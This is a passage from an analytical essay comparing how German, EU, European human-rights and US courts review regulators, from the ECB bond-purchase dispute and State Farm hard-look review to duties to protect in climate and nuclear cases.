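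More than 1,700 people complained to the Constitutional Court about the ECB's programme. The EU treaties give the ECB power over monetary policy but leave economic policy mainly to the member states. The complainants thought that a programme this big was economic policy, and that it broke the treaties' ban on central banks financing governments. As ordinary citizens they had almost no chance of suing the ECB in the EU courts, so in Germany they relied on their right to vote. That right means less if an EU body takes over powers that the Bundestag never gave away. The government and the Bundestag therefore have a duty to resist, which gave German voters a way to challenge the ECB.

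The Constitutional Court first asked the Court of Justice whether the programme was lawful. In December 2018, fifteen judges of that court ruled in *Weiss* that it was. *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) summarises the ruling. The judges classed the programme as monetary policy because of its aim and the tools it used. Any measure that moves inflation also affects the wider economy, so the ECB could foresee and knowingly accept such effects without straying into economic policy.

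In *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union reviewed the programme's proportionality only for manifest errors and found none. Interest rates were already at their lower limit, the ECB had spent several months buying private assets, and a smaller or shorter programme might not have worked as well or as quickly. At the final step, the judges said that the ECB had weighed the various interests involved, but their example was the risk of losses for the central banks themselves. In the parts of its decision quoted in the judgment, the ECB called the programme "a proportionate measure" and explained how it would raise lending and inflation, but did not mention how low interest rates would affect savers or house prices.

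### Karlsruhe asks for reasons

The Constitutional Court normally accepts the Court of Justice's view of EU law, even if there are weighty arguments against it. It makes an exception if a ruling is objectively arbitrary and lets an EU body take significant powers from the member states. On 5 May 2020, it applied that exception to *Weiss* by seven votes to one. It called the Court of Justice's proportionality review "simply not comprehensible" and held that the ruling did not bind Germany on that point.

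The Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020) lists the effects the ECB should have weighed against its inflation target. The programme let governments borrow more cheaply and let banks pass risky bonds to the central banks. Savers lost money, and companies that would otherwise have failed stayed in business. The ECB had to weigh these effects more carefully as the programme grew and continued, but the judges could not find that it had ever weighed them.

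The heater manufacturer uses proportionality to protect its own property from a regulator, but the German judges used it to protect the member states' powers from the ECB. They reasoned that a monetary measure with large enough economic effects has become economic policy. Their argument was mainly about the fourth step, fair balance. The Court of Justice had considered, though not very closely, whether the programme would work and whether a smaller one would be enough.

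The judges said they could not tell whether buying the bonds was proportionate without seeing how the ECB had balanced its aim against the side effects. Egidy (2021), in *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy-making*, calls this a procedural approach to proportionality and notes that the court left open a review of the substance in a future case. The judges also rejected the complaint that the ECB was illegally financing governments, partly because it could buy no more than a third of any one bond issue.

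The remedy was close to a US remand. The Bundesbank could keep taking part in the purchases for a transition period of up to three months, but would then have to stop unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision that gave comprehensible reasons why the programme was proportionate. Unlike an American court, the Constitutional Court had no authority over the body that had to give the reasons, so it addressed its orders to the German institutions and left them to obtain the reasons from the ECB.

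### How the conflict ended

Three days after the ruling, the Court of Justice's press office pointed out that only the Court of Justice could declare an EU institution's act contrary to EU law. The ECB could not follow the German court's instructions without accepting orders from one national court among many, but if it ignored them, it might lose the largest national central bank from its main programme.

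To get round this, the ECB's Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of its bond purchases at an ordinary monetary policy meeting in early June, and published an account of the discussion later that month. The ECB also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents, some of them confidential, to the German government and parliament. The finance ministry was satisfied, and on 2 July a large majority in the Bundestag declared that the ECB had met the court's requirements. The Bundesbank went on buying bonds.

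The ECB never adopted the formal new decision that the judges had described. Some of the complainants asked the Constitutional Court to enforce its judgment. In April 2021 it refused, because the government and the Bundestag had wide latitude in how they responded, and because its earlier ruling did not cover the content of the ECB's new assessment. Anyone who wanted to challenge that assessment would have to bring a new case. In the dispute over old copper telephone cables, by contrast, the Federal Administrative Court had refused to let the Federal Network Agency repair a decision with other documents. The ECB was allowed to do roughly that, perhaps because the Constitutional Court did not want to risk the consequences of the Bundesbank withdrawing from the bond purchases.

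In June 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against Germany for breaching the primacy of EU law. It closed them that December, after the German government formally recognised the authority of the Court of Justice and promised to use all the means it had to avoid a repetition. It is hard to see what means it has, since the government cannot tell the Constitutional Court how to decide cases.

### Did the judges take over monetary policy?

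The main criticism of the ruling is that the judges used proportionality to take over a policy judgment. Lord Leggatt's complaint about fair balance applies with more force here, because the judges wanted the ECB to weigh inflation against effects such as higher rents in Munich, and no individual rights limited which effects counted. Deciding which effects count is already much of the policy choice. In its summary, the Constitutional Court mentions losses to savers but not the people who kept their jobs because of cheaper credit.

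The ECB was accused of straying into economic policy, but the ruling also pushed it in that direction by requiring it to weigh up public debt, pensions and property prices. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) answers that a body without a mandate for economic policy may still take economic effects into account. This is true of side effects in general. It is less clear what the ECB should do if it expects a programme to restore price stability, its primary duty under the treaties, but also to hurt savers badly.

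Many German lawyers objected more to how the Constitutional Court treated *Weiss* than to its demand for reasons. The court said it had to allow the EU Court of Justice a margin of error, but then called a seemingly unanimous judgment by fifteen judges incomprehensible. It held that an excess of power can be "manifest" even if only careful legal analysis reveals it. Advocate General Emiliou later said much the same about an expert authority's errors, but he was not proposing that one court should disregard another. Several law professors advised the Bundestag's EU affairs committee on how to respond, and *The Ultra Vires Ruling* cites articles that some of them later published, including one titled *Karlsruher Unheil* ("Karlsruhe disaster").

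The defence of the German judges' position starts from the chain of legitimacy. The German constitution permits an independent central bank because the bank's mandate is narrow. In *Weiss*, the Court of Justice let the ECB define its own inflation target, choose its own tools and assess its own side effects, and checked each of these only for manifest errors. The German judges thought this combination of wide discretion and light review "paves the way for a continual erosion" of national powers. They had reason to worry, because a limit on an independent body's mandate does little if the body in effect decides for itself whether it has crossed that limit.

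The defence argues convincingly that there must be an outer limit, but less convincingly that proportionality is the way to draw it. A court can ask the ECB to identify the main side effects and explain why it thinks the programme is worth them. That leaves the choice with the ECB and gives parliament and the public reasons they can dispute. If the judges had decided how much in lost savings a given amount of inflation was worth, they would have been making monetary policy, with less expertise than the ECB and no closer link to the voters. They did not do this in 2020 or 2021.

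The demand for reasons had some lasting effect. In its new monetary policy strategy, published in July 2021, the ECB said it would consider the proportionality and possible side effects of its measures when making its regular decisions. The ECB had not changed the bond purchases themselves, and it ended new purchases a year later because inflation had risen far above its target.

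## What does hard-look review demand of a US agency?

A US agency must show in writing, before anyone sues, that it examined the evidence, dealt with the important objections and alternatives, and had reasons that connect the evidence to its choice. US judges routinely demand such reasons. When German judges made the same kind of demand of the ECB in 2020, they started a conflict with the EU institutions that lasted more than a year.

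Congress gave courts few instructions for reviewing agency decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), a court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron’s Redux*, traces the phrase to older cases in which judges asked very little of agencies. In 1936, in a dispute over how telephone companies had to keep their accounts, Justice Cardozo wrote that a rule could be unwise or burdensome and still be lawful. A court should intervene only if the rule looked like "the expression of a whim rather than an exercise of judgment", a test close to *Wednesbury*. By 1971, in a case about a motorway through a park in Memphis, the Supreme Court wanted judges' examination of the facts to be "searching and careful", though it still called the standard of review narrow. Judges have had trouble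 combining a searching examination with a narrow standard.

### The airbags that nobody discussed

The leading case arose from the US transport department's efforts to protect people in car crashes. The department required seatbelts in all new cars from 1967, but too few people wore them. It then turned to passive restraints, namely airbags and automatic belts attached to the door, which protect people without any action on their part. Over about sixty notices, the department imposed, amended, dropped and reimposed a requirement for passive restraints. For a while, carmakers could instead fit a device that stopped the engine from starting until the belts were fastened. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress banned rules that relied on it.

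In 1977 the department adopted a rule requiring carmakers to install either airbags or automatic belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in charge of car safety, estimated that these restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in 99 per cent of them, mostly belts that a driver could detach and leave detached. With the industry struggling and a new president in office, NHTSA rescinded the rule, reasoning that people would detach the belts and that the country would spend about $1 billion for very little extra safety.

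State Farm, an insurance company, sued. The obvious reply to NHTSA was that if the belts didn't work, it could require airbags, which it still considered effective. Yet "not one sentence" of its statement discussed that option, as Justice White noted in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). All nine justices found this arbitrary. White listed four failings that would normally condemn a rule:

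1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation runs counter to the evidence before it.
4. Its decision is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise could account for it.

Challengers can use the second failing without winning an argument about engineering, because a judge can see that a topic is missing. Deciding which topics are important is harder. White said that agencies need not consider every conceivable alternative, but that NHTSA had to consider airbags because they were already part of the rule it was abolishing.

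The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict that even 5 per cent more people would wear them. Surveys showed belt use more than doubling in cars with automatic belts, but those cars also had the engine-blocking device, and their buyers were unusual. White accepted that NHTSA could discount the surveys but objected that it had overlooked inertia. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20 and 50 per cent of drivers wore belts some of the time, and many of them might leave an automatic one attached.

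Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found NHTSA's explanation adequate. He thought a new administration could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the old one. White's point about inertia was sound, and NHTSA's own studies supported it. But the majority was objecting here to the quality of the agency's reasoning about drivers, which is much closer to reviewing the merits than faulting the agency for failing to consider airbags.

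### Reasons that come too late

In court, the carmakers' lawyers raised many objections to airbags, including problems in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. White refused to consider them because NHTSA had not given those reasons itself. Since a 1943 case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, US courts have judged an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave and on the record, meaning the material it had when it decided.

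A US agency must defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time. British ministers, by contrast, can defend a sanctions decision with reasons they thought of later, provided the court finds the result proportionate. The US rule is sensible because a competent lawyer can find a reason for almost any decision, and the public could not have commented on a reason that first appeared in a legal brief. But the rule can have little practical effect, because an agency that loses may reach the same result on different grounds. The Securities and Exchange Commission did so after losing in 1943, and the Supreme Court upheld its second decision in 1947.

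An agency's record can also omit the real reason for its decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary wanted to ask about citizenship in the census. The Supreme Court thought the choice was "reasonable and reasonably explained" on the evidence, but still ruled against him. Material from outside the usual record showed that he had already made up his mind and that his stated reason did not match his real one. Bolinder finds the ruling strange, since officials are allowed to have political motives they don't mention. He is right that it fits badly with the record rule. But if judges had to accept an explanation they knew to be false, passing hard-look review would depend mostly on good drafting.

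### What happens after a remand

An agency that loses in court can usually try again. In July 1984, thirteen months after *State Farm*, the transport department issued a new rule. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* describes it as essentially the 1977 requirement, phased in from 10 per cent of each manufacturer's cars after September 1986 to all of them after September 1989. The rule would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed strict enough seatbelt laws first.

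This time the department discussed requiring airbags in every car and rejected the idea. It estimated that an airbag would add $320 to the price of a car and cost $800 to replace, and it found that people feared the chemicals inside. New York State sued to require airbags and lost because the department had now considered them. The insurers had got passive restraints back, but on airbags, the point on which all nine justices had agreed, the department only had to write the missing analysis.

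While an agency reconsiders a decision, the court can cancel it (vacatur) or leave it in force. The words "set aside" in the APA suggest cancellation, and some judges think they require it. Since 1993 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has chosen between the two by considering how serious the flaw is and how much disruption cancellation would cause.

In a 2025 railway case, the Supreme Court recognised that a court need not always cancel a project's approval when the agency has failed to analyse environmental effects properly, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. Marotta, Stempel and Raphael, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expect more projects to go ahead even where a court finds an error. Leaving the approval in place avoids years of delay over a minor omission, but a better report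 on a railway is of little use once the railway is operating. An agency whose decision stays in force also has little reason to correct its analysis quickly, so the heater manufacturer could go out of business before the regulator finished its chapter on labels.

### Nuclear waste and the frontiers of science

Less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the Supreme Court issued a decision much more favorable to agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would never leak, so the boards counted the environmental effect of storing it as zero when considering a new power plant. The Commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain. The D.C. Circuit had held the assumption arbitrary because it prevented that uncertainty from affecting the decision on any plant.

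All eight justices who took part in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) disagreed, and Justice O'Connor gave three reasons. The Commission had made the assumption only for a limited purpose and was not using it to choose a storage site. It had balanced this optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. And it was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

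The third reason is the best known, but it is dangerous on its own because it gives an agency the most freedom where it knows the least. The Commission had done work that justified some of that freedom. It had published the ways in which water might reach the waste, including geological faults, a meteor strike and people digging, and its staff had modelled where contaminated water would flow. Nobody seriously disputed that a safe site was likely. In the case about wind turbines and red kites, the German Constitutional Court later required judges to check whether scientists had an accepted answer before relying on the authority's view. O'Connor did not require that step, though it would probably have made no difference on these facts.

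### New presidents and new policies

Agencies often reverse themselves after an election. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned a change of policy at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had tolerated isolated swear words on television for years before deciding that even one could be indecent. Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that a change of policy needs no better justification than an agency's first policy on a subject. The agency must show that it knows it is changing course and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain more if its new findings contradict its earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

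The FCC won again in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), after it relaxed limits on how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own in the same area. Opponents thought women and minorities would own fewer stations as a result. The FCC had little data on this and had received little when it asked for more. The justices unanimously held that it could rely on what it had, without commissioning its own study. White had expected NHTSA to explain why it wasn't looking for more evidence about seatbelts, so the standard seems to have become slightly less demanding.

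Reversals will probably become more common after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a six-to-three decision in June 2026 in which the US Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. Most US agencies called independent are therefore no longer independent of the president.

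The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Supreme Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal in a second case decided the same day. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the official argue her case.

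### One missing answer and 3,600 pages

In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had rejected more than 20 states' plans for reducing ozone pollution and imposed a single federal plan. It calculated how much industry should spend by assuming that all those states would take part. Courts then suspended the EPA's action against several states, which dropped out of the plan. The Supreme Court voted five to four to put the plan on hold because the EPA had never explained why it still made sense with fewer states.

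The EPA pointed out that it had written the plan so that the rest would survive if part of it fell. The majority replied that "awareness is not itself an explanation". Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought one could work out from the EPA's reasoning that the number of states made no difference to the spending limits. She also noted that the agency had received thousands of comments. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone had properly raised the problem. Barrett seems closer to *State Farm*, in which White said that a court should uphold an imperfectly explained decision if it can reasonably follow the agency's path. The majority's approach encourages companies to submit as many objections as possible and hope that the agency misses one.

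The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement for major federal projects, but does not require them to choose the greenest option. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, prepared a statement of more than 3,600 pages when it approved a new line to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit still required more analysis of the drilling and refining that the line would encourage.

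The Supreme Court reversed this decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The Court held that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on what to include in these statements, and that the Board did not have to study separate projects elsewhere. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the justices clarified the existing standard, modified it or announced a new one. Bolinder thinks the deference comes from NEPA itself, which requires only a report, and that a stricter statute would leave an agency less discretion.

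The two rulings are compatible, but only just. The majority in *Ohio* believed the agency had given no explanation, whereas the D.C. Circuit had an explanation of the railway's effects and wanted a longer one. EU judges similarly annul a decision for leaving out a factor but not for giving it too little weight. In both systems, much depends on whether the judge describes the gap as an omission or as inadequate treatment.

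### What Loper Bright changed

From 1984 to 2024, under *Chevron* deference, US courts often had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made some herring boats pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The majority held that the APA requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The agency's opinion can still persuade them, especially where it rests on facts within its expertise.

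The ruling did not change hard-look review. Congress can still give an agency discretion, and judges then decide the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. In the Utah case, for example, NEPA required a "detailed" statement. The court decides what "detailed" means, but whether this statement needed another chapter on refineries was mostly for the Board to decide.

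The line is harder to draw when Congress uses a word that calls for a value judgment. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the EPA could regulate power plants' toxic emissions if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary", and it made that finding without considering cost. Justice Scalia held that the agency had ignored an important aspect of the problem. He added that no regulation is appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good, which is about as close as the Supreme Court has come to the fair balance step, but he left the EPA to decide how to account for cost. Justice Thomas thought the main problem was a legal one, that the agency claimed the power to choose its own policy goals.

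The same thing could happen to the camping heater. If Congress allowed a ban on "unreasonably dangerous" products, one US judge could treat the heater's status as a question about what those words mean and decide it independently, while another could treat it as a judgment about evidence and defer to the agency. The choice between these approaches matters much more after *Loper Bright* than it used to.

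### How judges use the test

Judges' politics affect how they apply the test. A 2008 study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein examined how appeals judges had voted on decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. As Bolinder reports, judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to uphold liberal decisions than conservative ones, and Republican appointees did the opposite. The effect was larger when every judge on a panel came from the same party. Miles and Sunstein thought this strengthened the case for softer review. The two agencies they studied are unusually contentious, so the effect may well be smaller in less contentious disputes, such as those about railway signals.

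Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule counted 64 claims of arbitrariness that the Supreme Court had ruled on by 2016, starting with the term in which it decided *State Farm*. Agencies lost 13 per cent of them, or 8 per cent excluding cases they also lost on statutory grounds. Several of the losses, such as *Massachusetts v. EPA*, involved an agency's refusal to act. Gersen and Vermeule concluded that "hard look" is the wrong name for what the justices do, and that lower courts were not systematically aggressive either.

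They thought this was how it should be. Officials have limited time, money and knowledge, and sometimes have to pick a number without a strong reason for choosing it over others, as the German energy regulator did when it split the difference between two sets of experts. This is a fair defence of light review, but the figures support it less than they appear to, because the justices heard only about two of these claims a year and the count treats a case as an easy win even when the agency wrote 3,600 pages because it feared losing.

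That fear underlies the most common practical complaint, that judicial review slows agencies down. In a 1990 history of NHTSA, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that defeats in court had pushed the agency away from writing safety rules and towards recalling defective cars, which carried less legal risk but did less for safety. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an opinion piece, predicts that the weaker review of environmental statements could shorten construction projects by years.

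William Jordan, however, found that agencies usually still managed to put their policies into effect after the D.C. Circuit sent back their rules between 1985 and 1995. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied the Interior Department's regulations from 1950 to 1990 and found that it kept issuing many rules fairly quickly as oversight increased. Their method cannot detect rules that officials never started because they expected to lose, which was Mashaw and Harfst's concern. In the seatbelt case, at least, politicians caused most of the delay. Successive transport secretaries suspended, revived and abolished the requirement, while the department took only thirteen months to replace the rule after the Supreme Court's decision.

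### Should judges look less hard?

Bolinder, who helped represent the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, wants judges to review an agency's legal authority more strictly and its discretionary choices more leniently. He thinks they should first decide, without deferring to the agency, whether it has the power it claims. If it does, they should overturn only decisions that are irrational, unexplained or malicious. He thinks White stated the right test in *State Farm* but that Rehnquist was right about the detachable belts. He warns that courts will effectively bring back *Chevron* deference if they go straight to reasonableness without first deciding the legal question.

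His order of questions is sound, since a well-explained decision is still unlawful if the agency had no power to make it. He is less convincing in claiming that the text of a statute will keep judges' politics in check in a way that reasonableness review does not. Judges also disagree along party lines about what statutes mean, as the justices did in *Loper Bright*.

*The Uncertain Future of Hard Look Review*, a January 2026 essay series in The Regulatory Review, presents the wider dispute over the doctrine. Richard Pierce thinks the Supreme Court may reconsider *State Farm* and argues that the Court should keep a strong duty to give reasons, because policy otherwise swings too far each time the presidency changes hands. Eric Claeys answers that the doctrine lets judges second-guess choices that belong to officials accountable to voters. William Buzbee wants courts to enforce the doctrine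 rigorously against agencies that are dismantling regulations. Robert Glicksman would also keep it, but wants judges to distinguish an agency's procedural failures from decisions that are arbitrary in substance.

*Slaughter* strengthens Claeys's argument, because a commission that answers to the president has a better claim to speak for the voters than one that does not. It also strengthens Pierce's, because a president who can replace the commissioners can have them reverse a policy within months. Pierce would extend the duty to give reasons to the president. That would be a large change, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. If the White House tells a commission to drop a safety rule, a court can ask the commissioners for their reasons but cannot use the APA to demand the president's.

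## Can these tests catch a regulator that does too little?

Courts can catch a regulator that ignores a serious danger, or that declines to act on it for reasons the statute does not allow. They are much worse at catching one that acts but does too little, because there is usually no legal standard for how much is enough. In such cases, US courts examine the agency's reasons, while European courts apply a duty to protect people's lives and health.

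Under the proportionality test, a court first asks whether an aim justifies interfering with someone's right. Suppose the product-safety regulator knows about the twelve deaths and requires only a warning label. The manufacturer can challenge the label as an interference with its business. The family of a dead camper wants a ban but cannot use the test, because the regulator has not interfered with their rights. At the third step, the court asks whether a milder measure would have been enough, not whether a stricter one was needed. A regulator that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to choose the label.

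Hard-look review applies more evenly than proportionality review to regulators that do too little and those that do too much. The insurer in *State Farm* used it to challenge the repeal of a safety rule, and a carmaker could have used it to challenge a rule that was too strict.

### A right with two sides

German judges addressed state inaction by reading a duty to protect into some rights. Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, which protects life and physical integrity, forbids the state to harm people. Since a 1975 ruling on abortion, the Constitutional Court has held that it also obliges the state to protect them from harm by others. In 1993, in another abortion case, the court adopted the term *Untermaßverbot*, a ban on insufficient action. It is the counterpart of proportionality, which German lawyers also call the ban on excessive action.

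Courts apply the two bans differently. If the state wrongly searches a house, a court knows that the state should not have searched it. But if the state fails to protect people from a dangerous factory, it could have closed the factory, inspected it more often or moved the houses. Judges are reluctant to choose between these options, so they ask much less of the state than when it has done too much.

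### A reactor near a farm

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a plutonium-producing fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology, and asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was valid.

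The Constitutional Court upheld the Act in August 1978. *Kalkar Case 1* (Kommers 1997) translates the main passages. The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The judges took this to require the "best possible protection against dangers and risks". The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the consequences would be, the lower it had to be. But the authorities could license a plant even though nobody could rule out an accident with absolute certainty. The Act let them decide how much of this residual risk to accept.

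The judges derived the demanding standard of "best possible protection" from the Atomic Energy Act, and another statute might require much less. The sliding scale is also of limited help, because it requires a regulator to demand more safety from a reactor than from a paint factory but doesn't establish whether one accident in a million years is acceptable.

The judges defended the Act's vague wording by arguing that a fixed safety standard would soon fall behind the science. They were probably right, but a standard that changes with the science is harder for a court to enforce than a fixed numerical limit.

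They also refused to decide whether Germany should build fast breeder reactors, since no legal criteria existed for that choice. They did say that every branch of the state had to try to recognise dangers in time, and that parliament would have to act again if those dangers became probable, but they left politicians to judge when that had happened. Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the state government never let it start.

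### The climate order of 2021

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, on the way to climate neutrality by 2050. Children, young adults and others, including people in Bangladesh and Nepal, complained that this was too little. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) gives the standard. The state breaches its duty to protect if:

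- it has taken no precautions at all;
- its measures are manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate for the required protection; or
- they fall significantly short of that protection.

The German Constitutional Court found that parliament had passed this test. It said a plan would be manifestly unsuitable if it cut emissions without ever aiming for neutrality, and completely inadequate if it let the climate warm and relied on adaptation alone. The judges accepted that the 2030 targets might fit a limit of 2°C rather than the Act's own goal of well below 2°C. Even so, they could not find that parliament had failed to protect people's health, because greener cities and better flood defences might make up the difference within Germany. They added that parliament had no separate duty to investigate the facts or give reasons, at least in this case, although the same court had demanded reasons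 from the ECB the year before.

The complainants living in Germany still won on proportionality grounds. An expert advisory council had calculated that Germany could emit another 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 as its share of a global effort with a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The Act allowed a little over 6 gigatonnes by 2030. Because the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the climate, a later parliament would have to make very deep cuts in a short time, and these would restrict almost everything people do. The judges held that the Act's generous limits already affected people's future freedom, and that proportionality required parliament to spread the burden over time. They gave it until the end of 2022 to plan properly for the years after 2030.

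Within months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent, although the judges had let the old target stand, and brought the neutrality date forward to 2045.

The court had turned a complaint about too little regulation now into one about too much regulation later. This argument works well for carbon dioxide, because it stays in the atmosphere and the law will eventually force people to stop emitting it. It does not work for most other dangers. For example, if the regulator inspects too few heaters this year, campers will not face harsher rules in 2031 as a result. The argument also did not help the complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal, because they will suffer from the warming but not from German restrictions.

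### The older women of Switzerland

The European Court of Human Rights also recognises a duty to protect, which requires states to regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision, and to apply the rules in practice. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane had exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living next to it. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger about two years earlier, but the authorities had done nothing effective. The court easily found a violation because the danger had been identified beforehand and had caused deaths.

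A complaint about climate policy gave the judges much less to go on. An association of older Swiss women, a group at particular risk in heatwaves, argued that Switzerland was doing too little about emissions. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the judges divided the state's freedom in two. Switzerland had a wide margin in choosing its means, such as taxes or building rules, but a reduced one in deciding whether to fight climate change and what targets to set. The judges would check whether a state had paid due regard to the need to:

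1. set a date for carbon neutrality and a limit on total emissions until then, or something equivalent;
2. set interim targets capable of getting there;
3. show whether it was meeting them;
4. keep them up to date with the best evidence;
5. act in good time and consistently.

They would look at the record as a whole, so one shortcoming would not necessarily be enough.

Swiss law required a 20 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels by 2020, but emissions between 2013 and 2020 averaged only about 11 per cent below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a revised law in 2021, and Switzerland still had no binding targets for 2025 to 2030 when the European Court of Human Rights decided the case. It had also never worked out how much it could still emit, and the government said that no established method existed for doing so. The court was not convinced, and cited the German Constitutional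 Court's reasoning on the same point. It found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

Judge Eicke was the only dissenter in the sixteen-to-one vote on Article 8. He thought the majority had gone beyond what judges may do by interpreting the Convention. The referendum makes his objection more serious, because Swiss voters had considered a stricter law and rejected it. The government itself said the voters had rejected the means and not the aim, and the court held the state responsible for the gap in its laws regardless of how it makes them. That answers the legal point, but a government may find it hard to comply if its voters keep rejecting the means.

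The checklist also tests how well a state plans more than how well it protects people. A state with a carbon budget, interim targets and honest records has a good chance of passing even if its people would be safer under a stricter plan. This was probably deliberate, since the judges said it was not for them to determine exactly what a state should have done.

### Refusing a rule and refusing to enforce one

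Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA "shall" set standards for any pollutant from new cars that, in its judgment, contributes to air pollution likely to endanger the public. Private organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases. It replied that it had no power to do so, and that regulation would be unwise even if it had. It argued that voluntary programmes already existed, that rules might weaken the president's negotiating position with developing countries, and that the science was uncertain.

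In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four against the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. The majority called review of a refusal to make a rule "extremely limited" and "highly deferential", but reviewed this one fairly strictly. Under the statute, the decision depended on whether greenhouse gases endanger the public, and the EPA had relied on other grounds. It could decline to regulate only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide whether they did. If the science was too uncertain for any judgment, the EPA had to say so.

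The justices said they had neither the expertise nor the authority to assess the EPA's policy reasons, but they needed neither to see that those reasons were irrelevant to the statute. They did not order the EPA to regulate. In December 2009, under a new president, the agency found that the gases do endanger the public. Under a later president, it began withdrawing that finding.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take enforcement action over the use of the drugs to kill people. The FDA refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court did not review its reasons. All nine justices ruled for the agency, and most of them held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. The majority reasoned that an agency has to choose how to spend its staff and money, and that when it refuses to act, it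 generally does not use its power against anyone's liberty or property. This presumption has the same bias as proportionality, even though the US system does not use proportionality.

Goldberg (2017) compares the case with *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner*, in which drug companies sued the same agency over a rule that burdened them and the Supreme Court let the suit proceed.

The presumption has exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion*, a court can review a refusal to enforce if the statute gives the agency guidelines for enforcement, and perhaps if the agency "consciously and expressly" adopts an extreme policy of not enforcing. Justice Brennan would also have allowed review where an official had taken a bribe, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Heckler v. Chaney* notes. Justice Marshall rejected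 the presumption and thought refusals should be reviewable unless Congress had clearly intended otherwise.

Marshall's rule would have taken up some of agencies' time, but they probably would not have lost many cases under it. Murphy (1985) expected that courts willing to review refusals would rarely make an agency reconsider. Now, an agency that wants to do less can avoid judges by keeping a rule but no longer sending inspectors. It usually does not have to explain that choice, although it would have to explain repealing the rule.

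### Who can complain?

A firm can nearly always challenge a ban on its product in court. But the people a weak regulator fails to protect are often numerous, and many of them, like the next camper the heater will kill, can't yet be identified.

Germany's standing rules are fairly generous to individuals. In the climate case, the Constitutional Court heard the young complainants even though climate change affects everyone. It turned away two environmental associations that wanted to act as "advocates of nature", because the Basic Law does not provide for such complaints.

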